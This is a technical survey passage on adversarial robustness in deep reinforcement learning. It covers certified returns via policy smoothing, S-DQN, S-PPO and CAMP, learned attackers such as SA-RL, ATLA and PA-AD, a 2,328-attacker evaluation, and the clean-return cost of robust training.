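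Kumar and colleagues repair the proof in stages. They show that an attacker gains nothing by choosing at random. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a statistical result from 1933, identifies the event whose probability an attack can reduce most, among all events that are equally likely without the attack. For an adaptive attacker, this event can be too complicated to calculate. Kumar and colleagues therefore prove that, over all possible games and policies, an adaptive attacker can do no more harm than one who spends the whole budget on one coordinate of the first observation. That attacker does shift a bell curve by a fixed amount, which makes the calculation easy. If the agent reaches some return with probability p without an attack, then under any attack within the budget it reaches it with probability at least

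Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

For p = 0.95 and B = σ, this is Φ(1.645 − 1) = Φ(0.645) ≈ 0.74. It falls to 0.36 for B = 2σ and 0.09 for B = 3σ. The formula has the same form as CROP's with B = ε√H, so the new proof also establishes that CROP's percentile bound holds against adaptive attackers.

Applying the formula to every possible return gives a lower bound on the average return. Suppose the agent always earns 0, 10 or 20, and it earns at least 10 in 95% of runs and 20 in 50% of runs. Its average is 10 × 0.95 + 10 × 0.5 = 14.5. With B = σ, the two probabilities fall to 0.74 and 0.16, so the guaranteed average is 9.0. In practice, the probabilities are estimated from sampled runs, so the calculation also subtracts a margin for sampling error, about 0.014 for 10,000 runs.

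The bound cannot be improved without further assumptions, because Kumar and colleagues construct a game and a policy that reach it. In that game, success depends only on whether one noisy number in the first observation stays below a threshold. Ordinary games do not work like this, so the true loss is probably smaller.

The experiments used DQN on CartPole, Pong and Freeway and DDPG on Mountain Car. The smoothed agents trained with noise and also acted on noisy observations. On Pong and CartPole, their certified average return was higher than the return of undefended agents under an attack that perturbed only the steps where a wrong action would greatly reduce the return. An attack designed for the smoothed agents reduced their return by much less than the certificate allows. Kumar and colleagues say that either a loose certificate or a weak attack could explain this.

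Their Pong game ended after one point, or about 100 steps, and they report that the certificates do not scale to full-length games. The formula shows one reason. To guarantee that an event with 95% probability keeps a probability of at least 50% under attack, B can be at most 1.645σ. If the attacker uses an equal budget at every step, that allows 0.16σ per step over 100 steps but only 0.016σ over 10,000.

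### Training agents to act through noise: S-DQN and S-PPO

CROP adds noise to agents, most of which were not trained with it. Sun, Gao and Weng (2024), in *Breaking the Barrier*, found that this greatly lowers their returns. They averaged returns over Pong, Freeway and RoadRunner, rescaled so that an ordinary DQN agent scores 1 without an attack. Adding noise reduced the ordinary agent's score to 0.42 and a RADIAL agent's from 0.93 to 0.31. Under a weak attack, the RADIAL agent also scored lower with noise than without it.

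Sun and colleagues also argue that earlier tests overstated robustness, because ordinary PGD attacks the network at the clean observation, while a smoothed agent acts on noisy ones. Their *smoothed attack* adds noise before it computes the gradient. On Freeway, with a budget of 0.05 per pixel (about 13/255), their own agent's score fell from 34.0 to 32.0 under ordinary PGD and to 6.6 under the smoothed attack. On RoadRunner, it fell from 47,480 to 17,740 under ordinary PGD and to 0 under the smoothed attack.

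Their third objection is that CROP's radius depends on the range of the Q-network, which CROP estimates from sampled runs. With average Q-values of 3 and −3, σ = 0.1 and 100 noisy copies, the radius is 0.007 if the range is −10 to 10 and 0.086 if it is −3.5 to 3.5. With the 10,000 copies that CROP used, the radii would be 0.035 and 0.138, still about a fourfold difference. Sun and colleagues add that too narrow an estimate can make the radius far too large. But CROP clips the Q-values to the estimated range before averaging, so its certificate is valid for any range. A poor estimate can only shrink the radius or distort the agent's choices.

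For S-DQN, their agent for discrete actions, the certified radius doesn't depend on the range of Q-values, because each noisy copy of the observation counts as one vote for an action. The formula is the same, with vote shares in place of rescaled averages, so a 90% to 10% vote at σ = 0.1 gives a radius of 0.128. Voting helps most when one action leads by a small but steady amount. Suppose Q-values range from −10 to 10, and every noisy copy yields 3.1 for braking and 3.0 for swerving. Averaging would certify a radius below 0.001, however many copies the agent used. The vote would be unanimous for braking, and 100 copies would be enough to certify a radius of about 0.12.

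S-DQN puts a denoiser network in front of a trained Q-network to help the agent perform well despite the noise. Training changes only the denoiser. Its loss combines the error in reconstructing the clean observation with the ordinary DQN error, whose target is computed from clean observations.

PPO agents tolerate noise better, so S-PPO trains them directly on noisy observations, without a denoiser. For each joint force, it uses the median of the forces produced by noisy copies of the observation, because a few extreme values barely affect a median. Under an attack of length ε, this median stays between the Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ) quantiles of the forces produced without the attack. With ε = σ/2, these are the 31st and 69th percentiles. The range is narrow if the noisy copies produce similar forces.

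The table gives the rescaled DQN returns. The attack is PGD, in its smoothed version for agents that use noise.

| Agent | Clean | Budget 0.01 | Budget 0.03 | Budget 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DQN | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| RADIAL-DQN | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| RADIAL-DQN with noise added afterwards | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| S-DQN on an ordinary DQN | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
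| S-DQN on RADIAL-DQN | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.74 |

S-DQN is clearly better at large perturbation budgets, but RADIAL-DQN was trained against perturbations of only 1/255, or about 0.004. At a budget of 0.01, RADIAL-DQN matches the combination of the two methods and beats S-DQN on an ordinary network.

On Walker2d and Hopper, Sun and colleagues scored each policy by its lowest return under four attacks, two of which use learned adversaries. S-PPO, with smoothing as its only defence, scored 0.23, while SA-PPO scored 0.27 and WocaR-PPO 0.34 without noise. Training with both the SA penalty and noise gave 0.60. Smoothing seems to work best when added to a network that is already stable.

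The attacks in these tests are far larger than the certificates cover. A change of 0.05 in every pixel of an 84 × 84 frame has a length of 4.2. Certifying a radius that large with 10,000 copies would need noise of nearly twice the brightness range.

Sun and colleagues describe both earlier smoothing methods, CROP and policy smoothing, as adding noise only after training. That is true of most of the agents in CROP, but Kumar and colleagues trained their policy smoothing agents with noise. Sun and colleagues' comparison table also lists policy smoothing as a method for PPO only, although Kumar and colleagues used DQN on three of their four tasks.

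### CAMP: training on the radius itself

Training with noise makes an agent perform better under noise, but the loss has no term that favors a large certified radius. *CAMP in the Odyssey* reports that certified returns usually drop quickly to zero as the perturbation budget grows, and it adds the radius to the training objective. This is difficult for the return over a whole run because the radius has no closed-form formula. A program finds it by trying different budgets until the certified return falls to a chosen target ξ, and gradient descent can't differentiate through that search.

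CAMP's first theorem replaces the search with a formula. Take m noisy runs and let R be the lowest return among them. The average return under attack is at least ξ for every attack whose total length is at most

σ · [Φ⁻¹(P) − Φ⁻¹(ξ/R)],

where P is a guaranteed lower limit on the probability of earning at least R. With 10,000 runs, P is about 0.986. If the worst run earned 10 and the target is 5, the radius is 2.2σ, and for a target of 8 it is 1.4σ. The formula keeps only the first term of Kumar and colleagues' sum, so all the better runs count for nothing. If the worst run earned 0, like a lost round of Pong, the formula gives no radius at all. It is more useful as a guide for training than as the final certificate.

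The formula still depends on sampled runs, which have no usable gradient. CAMP attributes the drop in certified return to errors that build up from step to step, so it derives a radius for each step and uses that as a substitute training loss. Training can then enlarge the radius at every stored observation, much as the SA-DQN penalty enlarges the preferred action's lead.

The new loss can interfere with the DQN updates and inflate the Q-values. CAMP avoids this by using two networks, as Fischer and colleagues did with their provable student. A reference network learns Q-values by ordinary updates, while the main network imitates its actions and also trains on the radius loss. The method covers DQN agents with discrete actions. The paper reports certified average returns up to twice those of baselines trained with Gaussian noise alone, though the gain varies with the task and the budget.

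### Risk aversion and certified returns

An average return hides rare disasters. Li and colleagues, in the 2026 work on risk-averse agents mentioned with CARRL, certify a different quantity, the exponential utility:

U = (1/β) · ln E[exp(β · return)], with β below 0.

The utility is roughly the average return minus |β|/2 times the variance. Suppose one policy always earns 10 and another earns 8 or 14 with equal probability. With β = −0.2, the second policy has a utility of 10.1 and is better. With β = −0.4, its utility is 9.5, so the steady policy is better.

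Their method extends ReCePS, a return certificate that Mu and colleagues published in 2024. An attack changes the distribution of runs. The set of distributions an attacker can produce is hard to describe, so the method replaces it with a larger, simpler set. This set contains every distribution within a certain distance of the unattacked one, under a measure such as total variation. The worst-case return over the larger set is no higher than the worst an attacker can cause, so it is a valid lower bound. Duality reduces finding this bound to a problem with two unknown numbers. A small sample of runs is enough to choose these numbers, and a larger sample then gives the certificate with 99% confidence.

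Li and colleagues assume that the attacker perturbs only the first observation, arguing that this perturbation affects everything that follows. Their argument does not justify the assumption, since a real attacker can act later. However, a theorem by Kumar and colleagues does justify it, by showing that in the worst case an adaptive attacker with a total Euclidean budget gains nothing from acting later. The theorem also covers the other budget that Li and colleagues consider, which limits the sum of all absolute changes, because the Euclidean length of a list of changes never exceeds that sum.

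The experiments trained agents with different values of β and certified them with and without risk aversion. On Lunar Lander, the certified return rose as the training β went from −0.3 to −0.7, then fell at −0.8. The certified return on CartPole rose and fell similarly. The noise on Lunar Lander had a standard deviation of 0.05, and the paper considers budgets between 0 and 1. At a budget of 0.2, Kumar and colleagues' formula reduces a probability of 0.99 to 0.05, so the useful comparisons must be near the lower end of that range.

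A third task, machine replacement, helps explain the pattern. A machine wears out on a scale from 0 to 10, and at each step the agent can repair it for a cost of 2 or wait. Above 9, repair is compulsory and costs 5. The best policy repairs the machine once wear passes a threshold, and a risk-averse agent sets a lower threshold. If the threshold is 8 and the reading is one unit too low, the agent may wait until wear passes 9 and pay 5. With a threshold of 6, the same error only delays the repair until wear passes 7. An agent that is too cautious repeatedly repairs a nearly new machine, which lowers its certified return. This again happens at β = −0.8.

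S-DQN, S-PPO and CAMP had already raised certified returns through training before Li and colleagues, who call their work the first attempt to do so. Their new finding is that risk aversion alone can raise certified returns, without any loss term for robustness.

### Smoothing and bound propagation

Policy smoothing takes less compute than bound propagation while the agent is running, since it needs only one network pass per decision. Most of its computation happens beforehand, when the agent plays 10,000 episodes. CROP, which certifies single actions by smoothing, instead does most of its computation while the agent is running, with 10,000 network passes per decision.

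Smoothing gives a result that holds with, for example, 95% confidence, whereas bound propagation gives a guaranteed result from the network alone. Certifying returns by smoothing also requires running the policy in the environment. The 10,000 episodes come from one simulator. If the real robot is heavier than the simulated one, the certified return no longer applies, but a bound on the robot's action at a given observation still does.

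In exchange, policy smoothing guarantees a return even if the attacker changes many individual actions, and this holds for both discrete and continuous actions.

The largest practical difference is that policy smoothing's budget covers the total perturbation over a run. In a 100-step round of Pong, changing every pixel of every frame by 1/255 gives a total l2 norm of 3.3. To guarantee that a 95% chance of winning stays above 50% under such an attack, policy smoothing would need noise with a standard deviation of 2, twice the full brightness range, and hardly any Pong agent could play with that much noise. Its certificates are more useful when observations have few coordinates, runs are short, or attackers can interfere only a few times.

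## Attacks that are themselves trained: ATLA, PA-AD and a test with 2,328 attackers

Policy smoothing certifies the return of a whole run, but most certified training does not. For an SA-PPO or RADIAL-PPO agent, the best evidence about whole runs is the return under attack, which depends on the attack used. The Hopper agent that earned a return of 3,443 under one attack in 2020 earned 1,236 under another.

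### Attacks that plan one step at a time

At each time step, the simplest attacks follow the gradient of the network's outputs to an observation in the perturbation box where the agent's top action scores lower. MinBest minimises that action's score, while PGD takes many small steps and is usually set up to make any other action score higher. These attacks don't account for how much reward the agent loses by taking the wrong action.

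The *maximal action difference* (MAD) attack searches for the observation that most changes the whole action distribution, as measured by the KL divergence. For a robot, it maximises the squared shift of the mean forces divided by their variance, which is the quantity that SA-PPO penalises. MAD uses the policy network but no estimate of value, so it scores equal shifts equally. If the car should brake with a force of 0.6, an observation that leads to 0.3 scores the same as one that leads to 0.9.

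The *robust Sarsa* (RS) attack also estimates how a change in the agent's action would affect its return. The attacker records the agent's runs and trains a Q-function for its policy with Sarsa, which moves Q(s, a) towards r + γ·Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually took next. At each step, the attacker searches the box for the observation ŝ with the lowest Q(s, π(ŝ)). If a force of 0.3 has a Q-value of 2 in the true state and a force of 0.9 has a Q-value of 9, RS chooses the observation that leads to 0.3. "Robust" refers to an extra training term that keeps the Q-function from changing sharply with the action. Without it, the search could exploit errors in the Q-function instead of weaknesses in the agent. However, these Q-values assume no further attacks, so at the fork described earlier, RS would miss the lane that becomes deadly only if the attacker strikes again.

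### Finding the worst adversary by reinforcement learning

As the section on the SA-MDP explained, the worst adversary for a fixed policy solves an ordinary MDP whose actions are the false observations. A lemma from Zhang and colleagues' 2020 paper gives its transition probabilities and rewards. If the adversary reports ŝ in state s, the next state is s′ with probability

p̂(s′ | s, ŝ) = Σₐ π(a | ŝ) · p(s′ | s, a),

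and the adversary's reward is

R̂(s, ŝ, s′) = −[Σₐ π(a | ŝ) · p(s′ | s, a) · R(s, a, s′)] / p̂(s′ | s, ŝ).

The division averages the agent's reward over all the actions that could have led to s′. The adversary receives a large negative constant for any report outside B(s), so the best adversary never uses one.

Suppose the car brakes with probability 0.9 when it sees a wall and 0.2 when the adversary hides it. Braking earns 0. If the car drives on, it crashes half the time, for a reward of −100, and otherwise earns 1. If the adversary reports the truth, the car crashes with probability 0.05, and the adversary's expected reward is 0.05 × 100 − 0.05 × 1 = 4.95. Hiding the wall raises the crash probability to 0.4 and the expected reward to 39.6.

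*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) turned the lemma into an attack that later papers call SA-RL. A neural network outputs a change Δ to the observation, and the program moves s + Δ back into the box if it lies outside. Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can train the network, without access to the agent's weights or gradients.

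A trained adversary may be weaker than the worst possible one, but SA-RL was much stronger than earlier attacks. On Ant and HalfCheetah, RS made ordinary agents stop moving and earn less than a tenth of their normal reward, while SA-RL made them run in the wrong direction and collect large negative rewards.

Zhang and colleagues also use a small grid world to separate weaknesses of the neural network from weaknesses of the policy itself. The agent earns 1 for reaching a target and −1 for each trap it enters, and the adversary can report any of the four neighbouring cells instead of the true one. The agent stores its policy in a table, so no network is involved. Without an adversary it reaches the target, but the worst adversary makes it enter a trap again and again. The policy is vulnerable because neighbouring cells call for different moves, and a penalty that smooths a network does not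 directly address this. A policy that remembers past observations can still reach the target under the same adversary.

### ATLA: training against a learned adversary

ATLA (alternating training with learned adversaries) uses the attack during training:

1. Hold the agent fixed and train the adversary with PPO for a while.
2. Hold the adversary fixed and train the agent on the perturbed observations.
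3. Repeat both steps until training ends.

Zhang and colleagues also gave the agent an LSTM, because past observations help against a fixed adversary, and found the LSTM policy more robust than a network without memory. On four MuJoCo robots, ATLA beat explicit penalties in some tasks, and combining ATLA with a penalty gave the best results.

Alternating training need not converge. In the three-state ring from the SA-MDP section, the best ordinary policy moves when it sees state 1 and stays when it sees state 2 or 3. The worst-case adversary for this policy reports state 1 as 2, and states 2 and 3 as 1. The agent's best response is to stay when it sees 1 and move when it sees 2, which earns the full 100. The adversary then reports states 1 and 2 truthfully and state 3 as 2, which reduces the return to 0. The agent's best response to this is its original policy, and the cycle starts again.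 ATLA changes the agent and the adversary gradually, which may dampen such cycles but does not rule them out.

ATLA also produces no certificate, and it needs extra runs to train the adversary. It is mostly limited to robots with few sensor readings, because an adversary attacking a stack of four Atari frames would have to choose 28,224 pixel changes at every step.

### PA-AD: a director and an actor

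Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, make the adversary's problem smaller. Showing the agent ŝ instead of s has the same effect as replacing its action probabilities π(· | s) with π(· | ŝ). An Atari game has at most 18 actions, so an attacker can plan over at most 18 probabilities instead of thousands of pixels.

Their attack, PA-AD (policy adversarial actor director), has two parts. A *director*, trained by reinforcement learning, proposes a direction in which to push the action probabilities. An *actor* then searches the box, without reinforcement learning, for the observation that pushes them as far as possible in that direction. Suppose the car's probabilities are 0.67 for braking, 0.24 for swerving and 0.09 for driving on. The director might propose less braking and more driving on, and the actor might find an observation that changes the probabilities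 to 0.42, 0.24 and 0.34. Over many runs, the director learns which pushes lead to crashes later, including pushes that do no immediate harm.

An attacker loses nothing by pushing the policy as far as possible. If it mixes other action probabilities into the policy at one state, the return moves in one direction as their share grows, so one end of the range is at least as harmful as any point in between. Sun and colleagues prove that some optimal attack always lies on the outer boundary of the policies that the attacker can produce. The proof assumes that the actor finds the farthest point exactly, but a gradient search may stop before reaching it.

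Unlike SA-RL, PA-AD needs access to the agent's network, which developers have when they test their own agent. Sun and colleagues report that PA-AD beat earlier attacks across Atari and MuJoCo tasks, but the 2026 test described below does not confirm this for robots.

### How far the published agents fell

Liang and colleagues' tests of WocaR-RL included two learned attacks, SA-RL and PA-AD. The SA-PPO agents there have almost the same clean returns on Hopper and Walker2d as the ones trained with relaxation in 2020, so they are probably the same agents. With the learned attacks included, their lowest return fell from 1,224 to 856 on Hopper and from 2,076 to 1,042 on Walker2d. RADIAL-PPO lost between 43% and 73% of its clean return on the four robots.

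### New bounds with the SA penalty in them

Developers had noticed that adding the SA penalty to other methods usually makes agents more robust. Andam and colleagues, who corrected the constant in the SA bound, try to explain this. Let the *gap* be the agent's return without an attack minus its return under the worst attack, and let D̄ be the average over visited states of the largest total variation distance within the box. They prove three bounds:

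- SA: gap ≤ α · D̄
- RADIAL: gap ≤ −(average advantage of the attacked agent's actions)/(1 − γ) + α_A · D̄
- WocaR: gap ≤ −(average worst-case advantage of the unattacked agent's actions)/(1 − γ) + 2α · D̄

Here α is the corrected constant, α_A is 2γ·max|A|/(1 − γ)², and the worst-case advantage assumes an attack at every later step. The RADIAL loss corresponds to the first term of the RADIAL bound. That term measures how bad the attacked agent's actions are in the states the unattacked agent visits. The distance term accounts for the attacked agent ending up in other states.

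The distance term is also much larger than the advantage term. In the RADIAL example, the advantages are 0.6 for braking, 0.2 for swerving and −5.4 for driving on. If an attack changes the probabilities of these actions from 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in every state, the average advantage under attack is −0.72. With γ = 0.99, this contributes 72, while the distance of 0.17 contributes about 18,000.

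The WocaR bound is correct but adds nothing to the SA bound. By a standard identity that the paper also uses, the gap equals the average worst-case advantage of the unattacked agent's actions, divided by 1 − γ. Substituting this into the WocaR bound gives gap ≤ −gap + 2α·D̄, which simplifies to the SA bound. The WocaR bound therefore cannot explain why the two methods work well together.

Another theorem in the paper explains this better by giving a lower limit on how much one update improves the attacked return. The limit is the average worst-case advantage of the new policy's actions, divided by 1 − γ, minus penalties for D̄ and for the size of the update. WocaR training raises this advantage, but the advantage is measured on the actions the agent would choose without an attack. Under attack, the agent may choose other actions, and the SA penalty limits how different they can be.

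### Robustness as a constraint

Robust training usually adds a penalty with a fixed weight, which developers choose by trial and error. Andam and colleagues instead maximise the ordinary return subject to a limit on the gap:

gap ≤ η · |current return|.

With η = 20% and a return of 100, an attack may cost the agent at most 20. Since nobody can compute the gap, the program uses one of the bounds, C, in its place. After each batch of runs it updates the weight λ of the robustness term:

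λ ← max{0, λ + step size · (C − allowed gap)}.

The weight rises while the estimated gap is too large and falls once the gap is small enough. The family is called RaC, for "robustness as a constraint". RaC-SA uses the SA bound, RaC-Radial uses the RADIAL bound, and RaC-Mono requires that the return under attack never fall between updates. In practice the program drops the terms for the size of each update, estimates the largest reward and advantage from recent runs, and scales the two gradients to equal length before applying λ.

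The constraint is probably too strict to work as described. At γ = 0.99, α is 20,000 times the largest reward, while the return is at most 100 times that reward. RaC-SA can therefore meet a tolerance of 20% only if D̄ is at most 0.001. For a single Gaussian action, that allows the mean to shift by about 0.25% of the standard deviation. If training never reaches that level, λ rises to its preset cap, between 0.05 and 1, and then acts as a fixed weight. A plot of λ over training would show whether this happens.

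The tolerance η also needs tuning. On HalfCheetah, RaC-Radial scored 888 under the RS attack with η = 10%, 4,680 with 20% and 3,769 with 50%. The results below use different values of η for different robots.

### A test with 2,328 attackers

Learned attackers are sensitive to their training settings, so a badly tuned attacker can make a fragile agent look robust. Earlier studies used 30, 50 or 216 attackers. Andam and colleagues trained 2,328 for each method on each robot: 1,296 with PA-AD, 600 with SA-RL and 432 with RS. They describe each as a different configuration, but their grids contain 776, each apparently run with three random seeds. Testing one method on one robot took about 1,382 CPU-hours, and the whole test took about 33,000.

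Every agent trained for 2 million steps with the same small network. Each cell gives the clean return, then the lowest return under the three kinds of attack.

| Method | HalfCheetah (0.15) | Hopper (0.075) | Walker2d (0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA penalty | 4,903 / 3,796 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 |
| RaC-SA | 4,983 / 4,802 | 2,276 / 1,074 | 5,763 / 3,866 |
| RADIAL | 4,054 / 4,028 | 3,487 / 859 | 3,114 / 543 |
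| RADIAL with SA penalty | 5,272 / 4,614 | 2,877 / 1,054 | 4,588 / 3,977 |
| RaC-Radial | 5,903 / 3,728 | 2,617 / 1,487 | 5,585 / 4,644 |
| WocaR without SA penalty | 5,666 / −89 | 3,317 / 596 | 6,403 / 185 |
| WocaR with SA penalty | 4,786 / 4,397 | 3,147 / 1,151 | 4,800 / 4,444 |
| RaC-Mono | 5,335 / 4,670 | 2,782 / 1,157 | 4,434 / 1,603 |

On Walker2d, the SA agent has the second-highest clean return and one of the lowest attacked returns, so a good clean return is weak evidence of robustness. Adding the SA penalty to RADIAL or WocaR raised the attacked return on all three robots, by 195 to nearly 4,500.

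WocaR's return of −89 on HalfCheetah comes from a version without the SA penalty. Liang and colleagues' published WocaR-PPO includes this penalty, weighted by how much the choice of action matters in each state. The version tested here with an SA penalty is closer to the published method, although it lacks these weights. Its worst return of 4,397 on HalfCheetah is close to the 4,269 that Liang and colleagues reported, but its 1,151 on Hopper is less than half of their 2,390. The two papers' results also differ on how much the penalty contributes. In Liang and colleagues' tests, WocaR-PPO without it still beat the methods that train against learned attackers, whereas here it came last on every robot.

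The results on Hopper are mixed. RaC-SA has a lower attacked return than the plain SA agent, and its clean return is about 1,300 lower. RaC-Radial is the most robust agent there, but its attacked return of 1,487 is less than half of the SA agent's clean return. On HalfCheetah, RaC-Radial's worst return is 300 below that of plain RADIAL.

PA-AD used two thirds of the computing time but found the lowest return in only 3 of the 24 cases, while RS found it in 13 and SA-RL in 8. These robots have between 11 and 17 readings, so PA-AD's smaller search space brings little advantage. Many of the differences are small, but no single attack would have been enough. For RaC-Radial on HalfCheetah, RS found a return of 4,681 and SA-RL found 3,728. For RaC-Mono on Walker2d, RS found 2,667 and PA-AD found 1,603.

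Two choices may inflate the reported returns. Andam and colleagues trained agents with many settings, dropped the weak ones, ran the full test on the rest and reported the agent that did best under attack, so they used the same attackers to select the agent and to score it. The returns are also interquartile means, which leave out the best and worst quarters of the runs. RaC-Radial's return on Walker2d under RS is 4,849 with a standard deviation of 2,002, so the robot may fall over in a substantial minority of runs that barely affect the reported return.

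### Attackers outside the box

A certificate for a budget of 1/255 proves nothing about larger changes. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, tested Atari agents on changes that can be made without knowledge of the network: brightness and contrast, blur, compression artefacts, small rotations, a change of perspective and shifts of a pixel or two. The paper measures the share of the clean score that the agent loses, from 0 to 1, where 1 means the worst possible score.

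The results at fixed settings do not show that robust training makes agents more fragile than ordinary training does, as Korkmaz concludes. On BankHeist and Pong, all the agents, whether their training was ordinary, SA or RADIAL, lost at least 98% of their scores under rotations of 1.4 to 3 degrees and under the small shifts. Blur on BankHeist lowered the SA agent's score by 0.3%, the RADIAL agent's by 98.5% and the ordinary agent's by 98.3%. These settings were the ones used against the ordinary agents, which may favour the robust ones.

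Varying the size of each change gave stronger evidence. Adding between 3.1 and 20 levels of brightness to every pixel made the robust policy collapse but barely affected the ordinary one. This is hard to reconcile with earlier results. Brightening by 3.1 levels is a perturbation of about 3/255, and Oikarinen and colleagues' SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN agents kept nearly all of their scores on BankHeist and Pong under PGD attacks of that size. Either PGD failed to find a very simple perturbation, or Korkmaz's agents, which were trained separately, were weaker.

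Bound propagation could in principle cover brightness changes directly. A uniform brightening depends on one number, so a proof only needs to cover a line of observations instead of a box with 28,224 dimensions. Rotations are harder because each pixel changes in a complicated way with the angle.

An attacker can also change the environment, so that the agent's observations are accurate but its situation is unfamiliar. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, used the cooking game Overcooked and let the attacker make up to three small changes to the starting layout, such as leaving an onion on a counter. In one kitchen, this reduced a RADIAL-PPO agent's score from 273.6 to 103.1 and an ordinary agent's from 341.8 to 36.8. RADIAL training helped in five of the six kitchens, but agents trained on varied starting layouts did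 better in all six.

### Changing what the picture means

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, argue in reply to Korkmaz that simple image changes are either visible to people or removable with a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn noisy images into clean ones. On Freeway, an agent with this defence, DP-DQN, scored 27.2 under a one-degree rotation and 26.8 under a one-pixel shift, compared with 30.0 under PGD at 1/255. Two members of the team also developed DP-DQN. Their reply supports cleaning the image before the agent acts, but does not help certified agents that lack such a filter.

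They then built an attack, SHIFT, that also defeats this defence. SHIFT trains a diffusion model on ordinary play to generate the next frame from earlier ones. During the attack, the agent's Q-function steers the model towards frames that make the agent choose an action that is bad in the true state, and another network keeps the frames realistic. In the driving simulator, SHIFT can remove pedestrians from a crossing. The table gives the return when the attacker replaces every frame.

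| Agent | Freeway | Driving simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DQN, no attack | 34.1 | 40.3 |
| Ordinary DQN | 1.2 | 9.8 |
| SA-DQN | 19.4 | 5.4 |
| WocaR-DQN | 20.2 | 5.2 |
| CAR-DQN | 10.2 | 0.9 |
| DP-DQN (cleans the image) | 21.8 | 18.8 |
| DMBP (cleans the image) | 22.0 | 20.8 |

Robust training still helps on Freeway. In the driving simulator, all three robust agents did worse than the ordinary DQN, but the standard deviations reach 5, so only CAR-DQN is clearly worse. On Pong, all three robust agents scored between −20 and −21 even when the attacker changed only a quarter of the frames.

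SHIFT requires the attacker to have the true state in real time, the agent's policy and control of the whole image. No certificate should cover its most harmful changes. If the attacker erases a pedestrian, driving on is the right action for the image the car receives, and a policy that provably acted the same on both images would have to ignore pedestrians. The car needs other information, such as a second sensor or its memory of earlier frames, which can reveal that a pedestrian vanished between two frames. One version of SHIFT avoids this clue by generating a consistent sequence in which the car has already passed the crossing, but a single true frame would expose it.

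## What robustness costs when nobody attacks

Most agents run without an attacker most of the time. If robust training lowers the clean return, the agent loses a little on every run but benefits from the protection only when it is attacked. Such a loss is likely because a cautious policy gives up actions that work well only if the observation is exact, and because training on loose bounds makes the network react less to its observations than the task needs.

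### The task's share and the method's share

The earlier car, whose sensor may overstate the distance to the wall by a metre, must brake a metre early to be safe, which lowers its reward by 1 on every run without an attack. No training method can avoid this loss, because the sensor can give the same reading whether the car is at the last safe braking distance or still has a metre to spare. The loss is worth accepting if attackers interfere with more than about 1% of runs, since a crash lowers the reward by 100.

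Loose bounds cause a different loss. Suppose a robot's joint force may shift by at most 0.4 when a reading is off by 0.1. A policy whose force changes by 4 per unit of the reading meets this limit. If bound propagation overestimates the shift by a factor of two, training reduces that rate to 2, and the robot reacts half as strongly as it safely could.

If another policy has a higher clean return and does at least as well in the worst case at the same budget, the method, rather than the task, caused the difference between the two clean returns. Failing to find such a policy shows little, since a better method might still produce one. Showing that the task forces a loss requires an argument like the one about the car, in which two states can produce the same observation but call for different actions.

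On Freeway, RADIAL-DQN scored higher than SA-DQN both without an attack and under PGD, and had certificates for nearly all of its steps. So at least 3.2 of the 4 points of clean return that SA-DQN lost were due to its training method. On HalfCheetah, WocaR-PPO beat SA-PPO both without an attack and under the strongest one. It recovered about 2,400 of the 3,485 points of clean return that SA-PPO had lost, so most of that loss was avoidable. The HalfCheetah evidence is weaker because it relies on attacks, and no attack is certain to find the worst case.

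### Gains, and what might explain them

Robust training sometimes raises the clean return, as SA-PPO did on Humanoid and CAR-DQN on RoadRunner. Such gains can't show up when an ordinary agent reaches a game's maximum score. On Pong, an ordinary DQN scores a perfect 21, so a robust agent can only match it or do worse.

Shen and colleagues attribute the improvement to the smoothness penalty narrowing the search to the kind of policy that tends to do well on physical tasks. The penalty may also help exploration, because a humanoid robot that falls early experiences little of the task, while a steadier one may stay upright longer and collect more useful experience. In both cases the penalty would help PPO learn, and better tuning might do the same without it. On Humanoid, retuning alone raised ordinary PPO's return by more than twice as much as the penalty did.

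Tuning matters as much for the robust methods, as RADIAL-DQN's sensitivity to its required lead on RoadRunner showed. A published clean return therefore depends on the method, how many settings the developers tried, and which of the resulting agents they kept.

### The bootstrapped curriculum

Wu and Vorobeychik (2022), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum*, made repeated runs and selection part of the method. Their framework, BCL, works as follows:

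1. Start from an agent that already withstands a small budget. In the main Atari experiments this is a RADIAL-DQN agent that withstands 3/255.
2. Raise the budget by 1/255 and train several copies of the agent, for 4.5 million frames each.
3. Score every copy by its clean return plus the average of its attacked returns at the new budget and the one before it.
4. Keep the best copy and return to step 2.

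A faster version skips budgets that the agent already withstands. On Pong, for example, an agent trained at 4/255 that still scores at least 20 under attacks of 5/255 and 6/255 is next trained at 7/255. Skipping halved the number of training runs across the four Atari games, and the resulting agents were about as good.

Each phase can train with the RADIAL loss or on perturbed frames. To perturb a frame, the training method takes a single gradient step from a random starting point, looking for the perturbation that leads the agent to the action with the lowest Q-value. Wu and Vorobeychik store each perturbation with its time step so later updates can reuse it.

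The table shows the clean return, then the lowest return under four gradient-based attacks at the largest budget tested. The curriculum agent is the strongest variant for each game.

| Game (budget) | Ordinary DQN | RADIAL-DQN | Curriculum agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong (25/255) | 21.0 / −21.0 | 21.0 / −21.0 | 21.0 / 21.0 |
| Freeway (20/255) | 33.9 / 0 | 33.2 / 7.9 | 33.1 / 21.2 |
| BankHeist (15/255) | 1,326 / 0 | 1,350 / 0 | 1,215 / 962 |
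| RoadRunner (15/255) | 43,390 / 0 | 44,595 / 0 | 42,490 / 25,325 |

The clean return barely changes, except on BankHeist, where it falls 10% below the RADIAL agent's. The test from the car example doesn't settle whether the task forces that loss. Another BankHeist agent, trained only on perturbed frames, scored 1,331 without an attack and 720 with one, so neither agent beats the other on both scores. The BankHeist and RoadRunner agents in the table come from a single run of the whole curriculum, whereas the other two are each the median of three runs.

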